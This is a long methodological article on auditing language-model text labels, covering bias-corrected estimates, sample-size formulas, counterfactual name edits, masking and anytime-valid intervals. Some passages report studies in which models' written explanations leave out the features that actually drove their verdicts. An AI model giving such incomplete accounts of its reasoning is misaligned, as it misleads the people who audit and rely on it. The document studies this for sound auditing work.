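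Adding model labels without a correction produced a significant difference in 30–38% of the cases where none existed, compared with the 5% that a valid test allows. Confidence-driven inference reduced this rate to the 5% level with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL also reduced it greatly. Using 100 human labels alone gave a rate of about 10%. How the researchers selected the texts for human labelling made little difference.

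The corrected analyses missed real differences more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points, mostly because an accurate margin of error is wider. In the comparison of the two channels, 1,000 human labels with PPI++ would detect a true gap of two points only about 40% of the time, and the human labels alone would detect it about 20% of the time. Uncorrected labels would detect nearly every gap of that size, but they would also produce many false findings.

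Baumann and colleagues suggest the uncorrected mixture for studies in which missing a real effect would be worse than reporting a false one. But a significant result from uncorrected labels is weak evidence. In their data, GPT-4o's uncorrected labels gave a significant result in the right direction for about 64% of real differences, and a false one in 26% of cases with no difference, so a significant result multiplies the odds of a real difference by about 2.5. A corrected analysis that found only 30% of real differences, with a 5% false positive rate, would multiply the odds by six.

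They also found that 1,000 human labels with no model gave the lowest overall risk of a wrong conclusion, about 20%. The theory that a tuned correction should be at least as precise as human labels alone holds only in large samples, and many of their tests involved few labels and uncommon categories. Their datasets were also so small that the human labels could make up as much as 70% of one, so the small analysis could share most of its data with the full one it was meant to reproduce. In a run of a million comments, 1,000 labels are only 0.1% of the data, and the model's labels can add much more information.

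Weak model labels add little to human labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested PPI++ on 5,360 comparisons in which a model's preferences agreed only loosely with people's, using 100 to 500 human labels. PPI++ did only marginally better than the human labels alone. A variant that first learned which comparisons the model tended to judge as people did was clearly better.

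### How many labels a correction needs

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) observed that there was no formula for predicting when PPI or DSL would outperform collecting more expert labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) provides one for averages, group comparisons and some regressions. When model labels are plentiful, tuned PPI needs about 1 − *R*² times as many human labels as a study that uses only human labels, where *R*² is the squared correlation between the model's labels and the human ones.

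For yes/no labels, the auditor can calculate *R*² from prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. In the comment run it is 0.06²/(0.0736 × 0.09) = 0.54, so PPI++ needs 46% of the usual labels. To detect a difference Δ at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of labels is

*n* = Var(*Y*) × (1 − *R*²) × (2.8/Δ)².

To detect a two-point departure from a target of 8%, the agency would need about 660 labels instead of 1,440. Comparing the website with the app at the same sensitivity would take about 1,290 labels per channel instead of 2,890. With the weakest Chatbot Arena judges, *R*² would be about 0.02, and the correction would save too few labels to be worth running.

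When the same items appear on both sides of a comparison, the relevant correlation is between differences in scores rather than the scores themselves. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares translation systems on the same sentences and shows that the share of human work saved is the squared correlation between the differences in human scores and the differences in automatic scores. A model that ranks texts well overall can still be bad at detecting differences between two versions of one text. Because the correlation is squared, a score that reliably runs opposite to human judgment is as useful as one that agrees with it equally reliably.

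Many projects have to correct dozens of estimates with a few labels each. If the agency wanted complaint rates for 30 topics, 1,000 labels would leave about 33 per topic, with fewer than three complaints in a typical one. Applying the average correction to every topic would bias the estimate for any topic whose errors differ from the average, as it did with the two channels. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) describes a safer way to use labels from other topics. For each topic, the method learns from the other topics how model scores relate to human judgments, adjusts the topic's scores to match, and then corrects the result with the topic's own labels. The last step keeps the estimate valid even if the topics have little in common.

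In a study of whether chatbots changed their answers to election questions according to the user's politics, this method narrowed the intervals substantially when labels were scarce. But Emmenegger and colleagues also prove that in large samples it can improve on PPI++ only if the relation between model scores and human judgments is not a straight line. A yes/no label takes only two values, and two points always lie on a line, so the agency could expect little gain from this method unless it had stored the model's probabilities.

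## Finding labels driven by irrelevant features

Correcting a count doesn't change the individual labels or explain why some are wrong. If the agency knew that one feature of the text caused many of the errors, it could change the prompt, hide the feature, or send the affected comments to a person.

In the earlier comparison of two channels, the model's specificity was 98% in one half of the comments and 95% in the other. Suppose now that the half with 95% specificity is the comments that name a well-known company, such as a bank or an airline, and that 8% of the comments in each half are true complaints. The model then wrongly labels as complaints 4.6% of the comments that name a company and 1.8% of the others. The agency doesn't know this, and it may not have thought of company names.

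### When a feature counts as spurious

A spurious feature is a property of the text that changes the label even though the codebook treats it as irrelevant to the category. The same feature can be spurious under one codebook and relevant under another. For example, an airline's name is no reason to label a comment a complaint if the agency counts only comments about its own services. But if the agency also counts complaints about its contractors, the model should use a contractor's name as evidence.

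In political research, a party name can be legitimate context or a source of bias. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." The sentence could be friendly or hostile, and knowing which party wrote it might resolve the ambiguity. The party name is legitimate context if, under the codebook, the labels are meant to record the party's position. It is a source of bias if they are meant to record what the words express, perhaps because the study compares how parties talk. The labels would then partly reproduce what the model already associated with each party.

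Researchers' judgment that a feature is irrelevant is sometimes debatable. When Camuffo and colleagues asked which of two business models would succeed, adding a sentence about a famous backer, such as Elon Musk, shifted the answers by 12–13 percentage points. They call this contamination. But a famous backer might improve a company's chances, so the shift is an error only if the question concerns the quality of the business model.

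*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses "bias" for any systematic shift in a model's decisions and treats whether the shift is appropriate as a separate question. Before testing a feature, an auditor can write down whether the codebook allows it to affect the label, because after seeing the results they may be tempted to excuse an inconvenient shift as legitimate context.

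### Changing one feature and relabelling

The most direct test is to change the suspected feature and nothing else:

1. Draw a random sample of comments that contain the feature.
2. Make a copy of each comment in which only the feature differs, for example by replacing the company's name with an invented one.
3. Have the model label both versions in separate calls, with the same prompt and settings.
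4. Count the pairs whose labels differ, separately for each direction.

The test needs no human labels if the edit leaves the true label unchanged. If the model's label changes anyway, at least one of its two labels must be wrong. The auditor found errors this way by reordering the codebook.

McNemar's test shows whether the changes could be due to chance. Let *b* be the number of pairs that the model labels a complaint only with the real name, and *c* the number that it labels a complaint only with the invented name. If the name had no effect, a changed pair would be equally likely to go either way, so the test uses

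*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

Suppose the agency tests 1,000 comments that name a company, and the name alone causes their extra false complaints. The model would label about 114 of the originals and 86 of the edited copies as complaints. If 33 comments lost the complaint label after editing and five gained it, *z* would be 28/√38, or 4.5, far larger than chance would be likely to produce. A test that treated the originals and copies as two unrelated samples would give a *z* of only 2.1, because it would ignore the pairing. Labeling both versions takes 2,000 model calls. Reading the 38 changed pairs takes about two hours and would show how often the original label was wrong.

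An invented name may be longer, odder or more foreign-sounding than a famous one, as well as not being famous. Matched controls help to separate these differences. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, paired each famous person with up to four other names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed from the full name by a single edit, and one unrelated invented name matched on region and gender. If labels shift only for the exact famous name, the cause is probably what the model learned about that person. The agency could similarly compare a famous bank with an obscure real one and an invented one. It could also change a plainly irrelevant detail, such as a street name, to measure how often any edit changes a label.

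The edits need checking too. A program can swap a name and confirm that the old one is gone, but for features such as tone or formality a language model usually has to write the new version, and it may change other things. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) had one model write the edits, used a program to confirm that the feature had disappeared, and had a second model from another family check that the correct label still applied. Rejected edits went back to the first model with an explanation. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, the correct label still applied to 94.

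That is a good record, but an error rate of 6% is larger than the 2.8-point effect in the comment run. If bad edits changed true labels equally in both directions, they would mostly add noise. But an edit meant to remove anger might often also remove the complaint, and the result would look the same as if the model relied on anger. So someone should read a random sample of the pairs, including those whose labels didn't change.

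Edited texts can also be implausible. Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, showed a model the same political posts under the names of three Spanish party leaders. A simple keyword rule flagged 46% of the posts as implausible under at least one name, because a post written on behalf of the government fits only the leader who heads it. They kept these posts but also reported the effect of the name separately for plausible and implausible attributions. An agency whose edits produce such mismatches could do the same.

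### Party names

Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated an earlier experiment on human coders by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer. The material was 200 statements about immigration and integration from Austrian election manifestos, with all party names removed. Each statement appeared in five versions, one without a party and four that began, for example, "We Greens" or "We Social Democrats". Four models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1) judged whether each version was positive, neutral or negative about immigration. The table shows how the party name changed the chance of each label, in percentage points, compared with no party name:

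| Party name added | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

The name of the centre-right People's Party made labels slightly more negative, though the effect was statistically clear only when the analysis accounted for differences between statements. Human coders had reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party.

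It is harder to say whether models react more strongly than people. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, an earlier version of the paper, put the Green effect at 22 points for people and 45.6 for models. The 13.9 in the table comes from a different regression on the same model labels. The regression behind the 45.6 controls for each statement's content, so that figure probably describes a borderline statement, whose label a party name can easily change, while the 13.9 averages over many statements that are not borderline. The 22 and the 45.6 can be fairly compared because they come from the same kind of regression, but neither is the share of labels that would change in a typical run.

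The party name had the largest effect on the least clear statements. Adding the Social Democrats' name changed 18% of GPT-4o's neutral labels to positive and none to negative. Human coders changed similar shares in each direction, as expected if they were unsure.

The checks from earlier in the audit would not have exposed this effect. The models' labels were consistent across ten runs, with an alpha of about 0.8 or more, and the two Llama models were almost perfectly consistent. Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. In a second set of 200 statements, on mostly less divisive subjects, the labels did not differ systematically by party. An auditor who tested party names only on routine topics could therefore wrongly conclude that they did not affect the labels.

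Yeste and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a newer model, the small open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which has knowledge up to June 2024. The model played 791 invented citizens who read 1,075 posts, shown either with no author or under the name of one of three leaders: the Socialist Pedro Sánchez, the conservative Alberto Núñez Feijóo, or Santiago Abascal of the radical-right party VOX. On a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), naming Sánchez or Feijóo lowered support for identical text by 0.10, and naming Abascal lowered it by 0.19.

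The newer model still reacts to political names, but its task was to imitate voters, who also react to names. The researchers wanted to study this reaction, which would be an error in an annotation task. The simulated groups ranked the leaders in the same order as every monthly Spanish poll up to the model's knowledge cutoff, but the match weakened for right-wing respondents from 2025. Even where a codebook allows party names as context, the model's information about a party may therefore be out of date.

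*From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) measured how post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, changed models' reactions to user profiles in fact-checking. It used 552 politically neutral claims from users whose profiles said "Proud Democrat", "Proud Republican" or nothing. Post-training made models in two Llama-based families doubt the Republicans' posts more than the Democrats', and it did the opposite in OLMo-2. The shifts were small, but because their direction differed, an auditor can't assume that the result of a party-name test on one model holds for another. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, so an agency using one of those should run the test itself.

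### Famous names in texts that say little

Wang and Song tested three models that were current in October 2026: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. They wrote short texts about ordinary people who had the same names as 995 of the people with the most-viewed English Wikipedia pages. The models had to label each person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender from the text alone, and answer "cannot determine" if the text didn't say.

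Some texts contradicted the famous person's real life, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others said nothing relevant, such as that the person had joined a community choir. The next table shows how much more often the models gave the famous person's real attributes when the text used the famous name than when it used an invented one, in percentage points:

| What the text says | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
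|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contradicts the famous person's attributes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing about occupation | 0 | 0 | 17.0 |
| Nothing about age | 0 | 0 | 14.9 |
| Nothing about country | 0 | 0 | 6.8 |

All three models recognised 93–99% of the famous people, so Claude and Gemini left out answers they could have given. GPT-5.6 Luna labelled the occupation as entertainment when a text said only that "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". Names that shared only a first name or surname with a famous person had no effect, and names one edit away from a famous one had an effect of about 1%. The effect was larger for people with steady attention on Wikipedia (30.7 points for occupation) than for those with a single month of fame (7.3 points).

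These errors are hard to find by ordinary validation. When GPT-5.6 Luna gave a definite answer about a famous name in a text that didn't contain the answer, it was right about the real person in 354 of 359 cases. An auditor who checked these labels against an encyclopedia would find almost all of them correct, although the texts supported none of them. Human coders who recognise the name may make the same mistake, and a small random sample may contain few such texts.

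The prompt can make the problem worse. Wang and Song added one sentence to the instructions and measured the effect on GPT-5.6 Luna's occupation labels:

| Sentence added to the prompt | Occupations supplied from memory (points above invented names) |
|---|---:|
| None | 17.0 |
| Work as fast as possible | 20.0 |
| Annotators with low accuracy will be removed | 25.7 |
| A bonus for every specific answer | 29.3 |

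A warning about accuracy made the labels worse by the codebook's standard. The model's guesses about the famous person would usually be accurate, so the warning may have encouraged it to guess. Prompts should define accuracy as agreement with the text and state that "cannot determine" can be a correct answer.

The names also influenced ratings of job applicants. When an applicant's profile mentioned only hobbies, a famous name raised Gemini's leadership rating by 0.28 points on a ten-point scale and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 0.22. The names had not changed Gemini's category labels in any test, so a model can pass this check on factual labels and still fail it on a judgment. These shifts are small, and the GPT result was not significant when Wang and Song tested it on new names.

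The 17 points apply to texts that contain a very famous name and no relevant information. If such texts made up 1% of a collection, the model would mislabel about 0.17% of the collection. The texts were also short and invented, and the models labelled each only once. But a similar error could occur in the comment run without any famous people. "Three hours with the airline again" contains little information about the agency, and a model that associates a particular airline with angry customers might label the comment a complaint. The party names also had the most influence on neutral statements.

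*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) reports a related pattern in labels for the political leaning of news articles. In election coverage, a topic's sentiment had a significant effect on perceived ideology in two zero-shot models' labels (0.034 and 0.056), while the effect in human labels was smaller and not significant (0.016). On strongly partisan topics, human and machine labels agreed. The difference between the model and human effects may be due to chance, so this is weaker evidence than the two experiments with edited texts. Still, all three results suggest that an auditor with a limited budget should test short and ambiguous texts first.

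### Regressing audit errors on features

Edits can't test everything. Nobody can change the topic of a comment and keep its true label, and an edited text may not resemble real ones. If the agency already has an audit sample, it can look for features that go with the errors the coders found. The simplest version is a linear regression,

*e*ᵢ = β₀ + β₁*x*ᵢ₁ + β₂*x*ᵢ₂ + … + noise,

where *e*ᵢ is 1 if comment *i* is a false complaint and 0 otherwise, and each *x* is a feature, such as 1 if the comment names a company. With that feature alone, β₁ is the difference between the two groups' rates, 4.6% − 1.8%, or 2.8 points.

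In 1,000 random labels, the coders would find about 23 false complaints among 500 comments that name a company and nine among the other 500. The standard error of the difference is 1.1 points, so *z* is about 2.5, and the agency would have about a 70% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. If it used the signed error instead, which counts a missed complaint as −1, *z* would fall to about 2.1, because misses are equally common in both groups and only add noise. It is therefore better to run separate regressions for false complaints and misses, and to use the signed error to measure how much the feature biases a comparison.

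The stratified audit sample of 311 labelled complaints and 689 other comments is much more informative about false complaints. About 177 of the 311 would name a company, and 40% of those would be falsely labelled, compared with 21% of the other 134. In the full run, the model labelled 11.4% of company comments as complaints and 8.6% of the others. Multiplying these percentages by the corresponding shares of false labels gives the rates of 4.6% and 1.8% again, but the difference now has a *z* of about 5.3. The agency should not compare 40% with 21% directly, since precision also depends on prevalence. In a regression on the whole sample, it should weight every comment by the inverse of its selection probability.

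Features often occur together. Comments that name a company may also be longer and angrier, so the regression should include length and tone if the auditor suspects they affect the labels. The number of errors in the sample limits how many features the regression can include. A common rule of thumb is at least ten errors per feature, so the 32 false complaints in a random sample would support about three features, and the 100 in the stratified sample about ten.

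A regression shows which comments have more errors, and editing a feature then tests whether it affects the label. If the regression points to company names but replacing them changes no labels, the model might be mistaking anger about other organisations for a complaint about the agency, in which case the remedy would be a clearer codebook. If replacing the names does change the labels, hiding them may help.

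The regression doesn't reveal errors that the coders share with the model. The names of the two most extreme parties swayed Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's coders, so labels made with the party names visible would hide part of a model's bias. If a name is irrelevant to the category under the codebook, the auditor should hide it from the coders.

### Searching for features nobody suspected

Two studies of language models as judges of other texts suggest that asking a model to explain its labels is an unreliable way to find unsuspected features. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that models favoured answers marked as new over identical answers marked as old, yet none of their written justifications mentioned the mark. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found strong effects of age that most models never mentioned. A few models mentioned ethnicity even though it barely changed their verdicts.

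A model's explanations sometimes reveal which irrelevant feature influenced a label. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The model explained that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the government. Auditors can therefore reasonably use explanations to choose which features to test, but they can't rule out a feature because no explanation mentions it.

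The agency can fit a logistic regression with one coefficient per word or phrase to all one million model labels, then read the phrases that best predict "complaint". This requires no human labels. Most of the phrases will be legitimate, such as "unacceptable" or "still waiting for a reply". If the list includes the name of a bank, that name may be an irrelevant feature affecting the labels.

The choice of ranking method affects which phrases an audit flags first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) compares two rankings on sentence pairs with three possible labels. A standard ranking puts "a man" first for the label "entailment" because the phrase occurs 65,744 times, although only 37% of those occurrences have that label, barely more than the 33% expected by chance. A ranking that gives less weight to frequency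 puts "a human" first, which occurs 1,236 times and has the label in 93% of them.

**Automated discovery with causal checks.** Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK goes further. A language model reads texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The program then narrows down the list:

1. It runs every pattern on 5,000 texts and keeps those strongly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
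2. It looks at texts that contain the pattern but whose correct label is a different one, and checks whether the classifier still leans towards the associated label.
3. It removes the pattern from individual texts with the checked edits described above, and keeps the pattern only if the classifier's probability for the label falls.

On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the program found ten patterns, such as negation words and a high overlap in wording. Edits confirmed that the classifier BERT relied on nine of them and the similar RoBERTa on six. One pattern made the odds of a label ten times higher in the data, but neither classifier relied on it. In film reviews, the program found words strongly associated with positive or negative labels. A simple model fitted to the labels would have reported them all, but none of the 13 that the program could test proved to be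 a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, since sentiment words are relevant to the task.

BERT and RoBERTa are small classifiers trained on labelled examples and could have learned their shortcuts from them. A zero-shot model gets no labelled examples, so its shortcuts would come from elsewhere, and the method may find fewer or different ones. The second step also needs correct labels, which the agency would have only for its audit sample. The program also can't find shortcuts based on tone or topic, because every pattern must be a piece of code.

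Arcuschin and colleagues ran a similar search on seven large language models that made hiring, loan and university admission decisions. One language model read 30 applications and proposed concepts that might matter, and another wrote versions of each application with more or less of the concept. They tested each concept on up to 2,500 applications with McNemar's test and kept those that the models rarely gave as a reason. The search rediscovered known effects of gender and ethnicity and found effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing. Most of the effects were small. A sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approvals by 3.7 points, and the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. The decisions were yes or no, like the agency's labels, so this method would be easier to adapt than UNMASK.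 Editing an application to change one concept can again change other things, and here a language model checked for that.

**Grouping the errors.** In *BiasScope* (2026), a stronger "teacher" model reads a judge model's wrong verdicts and its explanations for them, and proposes the biases behind them. This method needs correct labels to identify the wrong verdicts. The agency could have two people read the 100 or so false complaints in its stratified sample and write down what they have in common. They should also read a similar number of correctly labelled complaints, because a feature that is common among the errors may be common among those too. About 71 of the 100 false complaints would name a company, for example, but so would about 50% of the correct ones.

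When there are thousands of errors, software can help group them. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to recognise groups of toxic-comment errors from a language model's internal activity. The program chose the comments it was least certain about, and a person judged whether each belonged to the group. Groups defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred judgements. Groups defined by readers' reactions, such as comments that made people sad, hardly improved with fewer than 1,000. For one such group, comments that readers disagreed with, the best setup reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 judgements, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common the group is. The researchers had also defined the groups beforehand, so the experiment measured how quickly software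 can learn a known group, which is easier than discovering a new one.

### Testing many features without fooling oneself

Anyone who tests enough features will find some that seem to matter. If 20 harmless features are each tested at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Statisticians have several ways to allow for this:

| Method | Rule for *m* tests | What it limits to 5% |
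|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Accept a result if its *p*-value is below 0.05/*m* | The chance of any false finding |
| Holm | Compare the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure | The same, with fewer missed findings |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest *p*-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and accept the *k* smallest | The expected share of false findings among those accepted |

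The correction makes a small audit less likely to detect real effects. A *z* of 2.5 has a *p*-value of about 0.013, which is significant for a single test but not for one of 20, where the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025. With 1,000 randomly sampled labels, the agency's chance of detecting the effect of company names would fall from 70% to about 30%, and it would need about 2,400 labels for an 80% chance. The stratified sample, with a *z* of 5.3, would very probably still detect the effect.

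Findings that survive should be tested again on items that played no part in the search. Wang and Song split their list of famous people before collecting any data. They used 300 to look for patterns, fixed their hypotheses, and tested them once on the other 695 with Holm's method. The main results hardly changed. The occupation effect, for example, was 18.6 points in the first group and 16.3 in the second. But the leadership effect for GPT-5.6 Luna shrank from 0.36 to 0.15 points. Effects that stand out in a search tend to shrink on new items because some of them stood out by luck.

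If the agency split 1,000 human labels in half, each half would detect only large effects. It can instead use all its audit errors for the search, with a lenient rule such as Benjamini–Hochberg, and confirm the two or three best candidates by editing those features in new comments. The edits need no human labels, so the agency can use as many comments as it likes. If a feature can't be edited, the agency would have to pay for new human labels.

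### Masking names as a remedy

Once edits confirm that a name influences the labels, the agency can hide it. In Wang and Song's experiment, replacing every name with a placeholder reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's unsupported occupations, ages and countries to zero. Reminding the model that the person might only share a name with a public figure did the same. The reminder worked better than Vallejo Vera and Driggers' instruction to ignore party names, but they used older models and a different task.

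The two remedies also affected the gender labels, which could be inferred from pronouns in the texts. Masking raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 100%, because the name could no longer influence the label. The reminder lowered it to 77.7%, because it made the model less likely to use even clear evidence.

Masking can also remove information that the task needs. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that anonymising texts generally made models perform worse, especially the more capable ones. Giving each name its own substitute worked clearly better than deleting or generalising names, because the model could still tell who was who. Telling the models that the text was anonymised made no difference. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models predicted credit downgrades significantly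 better from original financial texts than from anonymised versions. They concluded that the lost numbers and names were useful evidence, and that the models' memory of later events did not explain the gap. This loss matters less when the codebook confines the label to what the text says, but it still matters if the names help the model follow the text.

Yeste and colleagues replaced the names of leaders and parties with placeholders, but a post that defended the government's record still revealed who had probably written it. Masking names may therefore not be enough to stop the model from recognising an author.

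In the comment run, the agency could replace each company's name with a consistent substitute such as "Company A" and leave its own name and its contractors' names in place. If this raised specificity to 98% for the comments that name a company, the number of comments wrongly labeled as complaints would fall from about 32,000 to 18,400. Precision would rise from 68% to 79%, and the overcount would fall from 20,000 to about 6,400. If masking also lowered sensitivity by three points in those comments, the model would miss another 1,200 complaints. The agency might accept that loss if it only needs a count, but the people who wrote those complaints might not.

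Before masking every comment, the agency can label a sample with and without names and look at the items whose labels differ, as Wang and Song suggest. Their labels differed for 12.5% of items with GPT-5.6 Luna, 6.3% with Claude and 1.6% with Gemini, and using the masked label wherever the two differed raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%. In real comments the masked label will sometimes be the wrong one, so before the agency adopts masked labels, people should read some of the comments whose labels differ, taken from outside the audit sample that first revealed the problem.

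## Accepting, correcting or rerunning the labels

After an audit, the agency has error rates with margins of error, but it still has to decide whether to accept, correct or rerun the labels. Before anyone reads the sample, the agency should write down how much error it can tolerate, because someone who has already seen an error rate of 32% can usually find a reason to accept it.

### Setting the tolerance

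Fang and colleagues advise researchers to base the target for the model's agreement with people on how the labels will be used, for example to compare groups reliably. With a target, researchers also know when to stop revising the prompt. The target should be realistic, because a model is unlikely to agree with people much more than people agree with each other. Fang and colleagues give an example in which agreement among four expert annotators was above 0.85, so a similar figure was expected from the model.

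Financial auditors plan in much the same way. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a US auditing standard, defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to fewer than all the items in an account to evaluate some characteristic of the account. Before calculating the sample size, auditors choose a confidence level (usually 90–95%), the error rate they expect and the highest error rate they could tolerate.

Suppose caseworkers will read every labelled complaint in the comment run, and the agency can spare 1,750 hours for comments that turn out not to be complaints. At three minutes each, that allows 35,000 false alarms, or 35% of the 100,000 labelled complaints. The coders found 100 false alarms among 311, or 32.2%, which seems to pass. But the one-sided 95% upper limit is

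0.322 + 1.645 × √(0.322 × 0.678 / 311) = 0.366.

The true share could plausibly be 36.6%, so the agency has not shown that the labels are within its 35% tolerance. If the true share were exactly 35% and the agency accepted labels whenever the estimate was below 35%, it would accept them in about half of all audits. If it instead required the upper limit to be below 35%, it would accept them in only about 5% of audits.

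This stricter rule also rejects some good labels. With 311 comments, a run whose true share of false alarms is 32% would pass only about 30% of the time. The agency would need about 1,500 labelled complaints to raise that chance to 80%, so it should choose the tolerance before the sample size.

### Choosing what to do

| Decision | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Accept the labels | The upper limit on the error that matters is below the tolerance |
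| Correct the totals | The use needs only a count, comparison or regression, and the corrected figure is precise enough |
| Have people label one stratum | Many of the errors are in a group small enough to read |
| Rewrite the codebook or prompt and rerun | The errors share a cause that better instructions could remove |

Correcting the total is enough for a yearly count. Suppose the agency requires its published total to be within 10,000 of the truth. The model's estimated overcount is 20,400, give or take 9,300, so the raw total doesn't meet the requirement. The corrected total of 79,600 has the same margin and does meet it, although more than 40,000 individual labels are still wrong. If the tolerance were 5,000, the agency would need about 3,500 audit labels to publish even the corrected total.

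If the agency automatically opens a formal case for every labelled complaint and can tolerate errors in 10% of cases, the labels are clearly not accurate enough, because their precision is 68%, with an interval of 63% to 73%. Correcting the total would not fix the individual labels.

The agency could have people read all 100,000 comments labelled as complaints, which would take 5,000 hours. If comments that name a company draw more false alarms, as in the earlier example, it could have people read only the 57,000 that name one. That would take 2,850 hours and remove about 23,000 false alarms. Overall precision would rise to 88%, just short of the target.

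Neither review would find the complaints the model missed. The audit found nine misses among 689 comments, which puts sensitivity between 75% and 93%. Finding the rest by hand would mean reading 900,000 comments, so if missed complaints matter, the only practical remedy is to improve the codebook and rerun the model.

The decision can differ between categories in the same project. *The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) compared GPT-4, now an old model, with human coding of news articles about protests. GPT-4 was 82–85% accurate on whether police were present but only 46–50% accurate on the size of the protest, which was coded into six categories. Lin and Zhang suggest letting a model do the main coding when the collection is large, the task is simple and the tolerance for error is high, and otherwise using it to assist human coders. Camuffo and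 colleagues would allow models at most an advisory role in decisions that have legal, ethical or material consequences for individuals, such as hiring or clinical diagnosis.

### Why repeated looks break ordinary intervals

If an agency narrowly misses its tolerance, then keeps reading a few more comments and rechecking until the result is good enough, its 95% intervals will no longer contain the true value 95% of the time.

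Suppose the agency wants to show that fewer than 3% of the labels in a stratum are wrong, and in truth exactly 3% are, so it should not accept them. Any of three results would put the upper limit just below 3%. An agency that chose one of these sample sizes in advance would wrongly accept the labels at most 5% of the time. An agency that checked at all three points would have three chances:

| Labels read | Errors allowed | Chance of wrongly accepting at this check |
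|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 157 | 1 | 2.6% |
| 208 | 2 | 1.8% |
| Total | | 9.2% |

If an auditor stops when the sample looks good and checks more labels when it doesn't, the audit is more likely to pass bad labels by chance. This risk grows with the number of looks at the results. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes McPherson's calculation that ten looks raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated 100 looks and got 37.6%. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), someone who keeps looking without limit will, under most typical conditions, eventually reject a true hypothesis.

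*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

One solution is for the auditor to fix the number and timing of the looks beforehand. McPherson found that a significance threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. This makes each interval about 30% wider.

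### Intervals that allow continuous looking

An anytime-valid interval keeps its guarantee however often the auditor looks and whenever the auditor stops. The idea comes from betting. In the 3% example, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that fewer than 3% of the labels are wrong. Each correct label multiplies the money by 1.015, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.515. If exactly 3% are wrong, the average multiplier is

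0.97 × 1.015 + 0.03 × 0.515 = 1,

so the game is fair. A gambler in a fair game who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however long the game lasts. If the money reaches $20, the agency can therefore rule out an error rate of 3% at that moment, with the usual 5% risk. To get an interval, a program plays such a game against every possible error rate and keeps the rates at which the money has never reached $20.

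Looking at the results during the audit requires a larger sample. The betting method needs 202 correct labels in a row, compared with 100 for a sample size fixed in advance, and about 45 more correct labels for each wrong one.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, use this idea to estimate an average human label, such as the share of headlines that contain misinformation:

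1. Several cheap models judge each item as it arrives.
2. A program uses the human labels collected so far to predict how uncertain a person's label for this item is. It sends the item to a person with a probability that rises with that uncertainty and never drops below a fixed minimum.
3. Each human label counts in inverse proportion to its selection probability, and the models' judgments of all the items reduce the noise, much as in PPI.
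4. The program updates the interval, and the auditor stops when it is narrow enough.

The guarantee requires the items to be independent draws from a population that doesn't change. The program must set each item's selection probability before it receives the human label. The human labels must also be free of mistakes, which no real coders can promise. The method makes no assumptions about the models' accuracy. In a simulation where the models' errors had a correlation of about 0.82, the intervals still contained the true value as often as they should.

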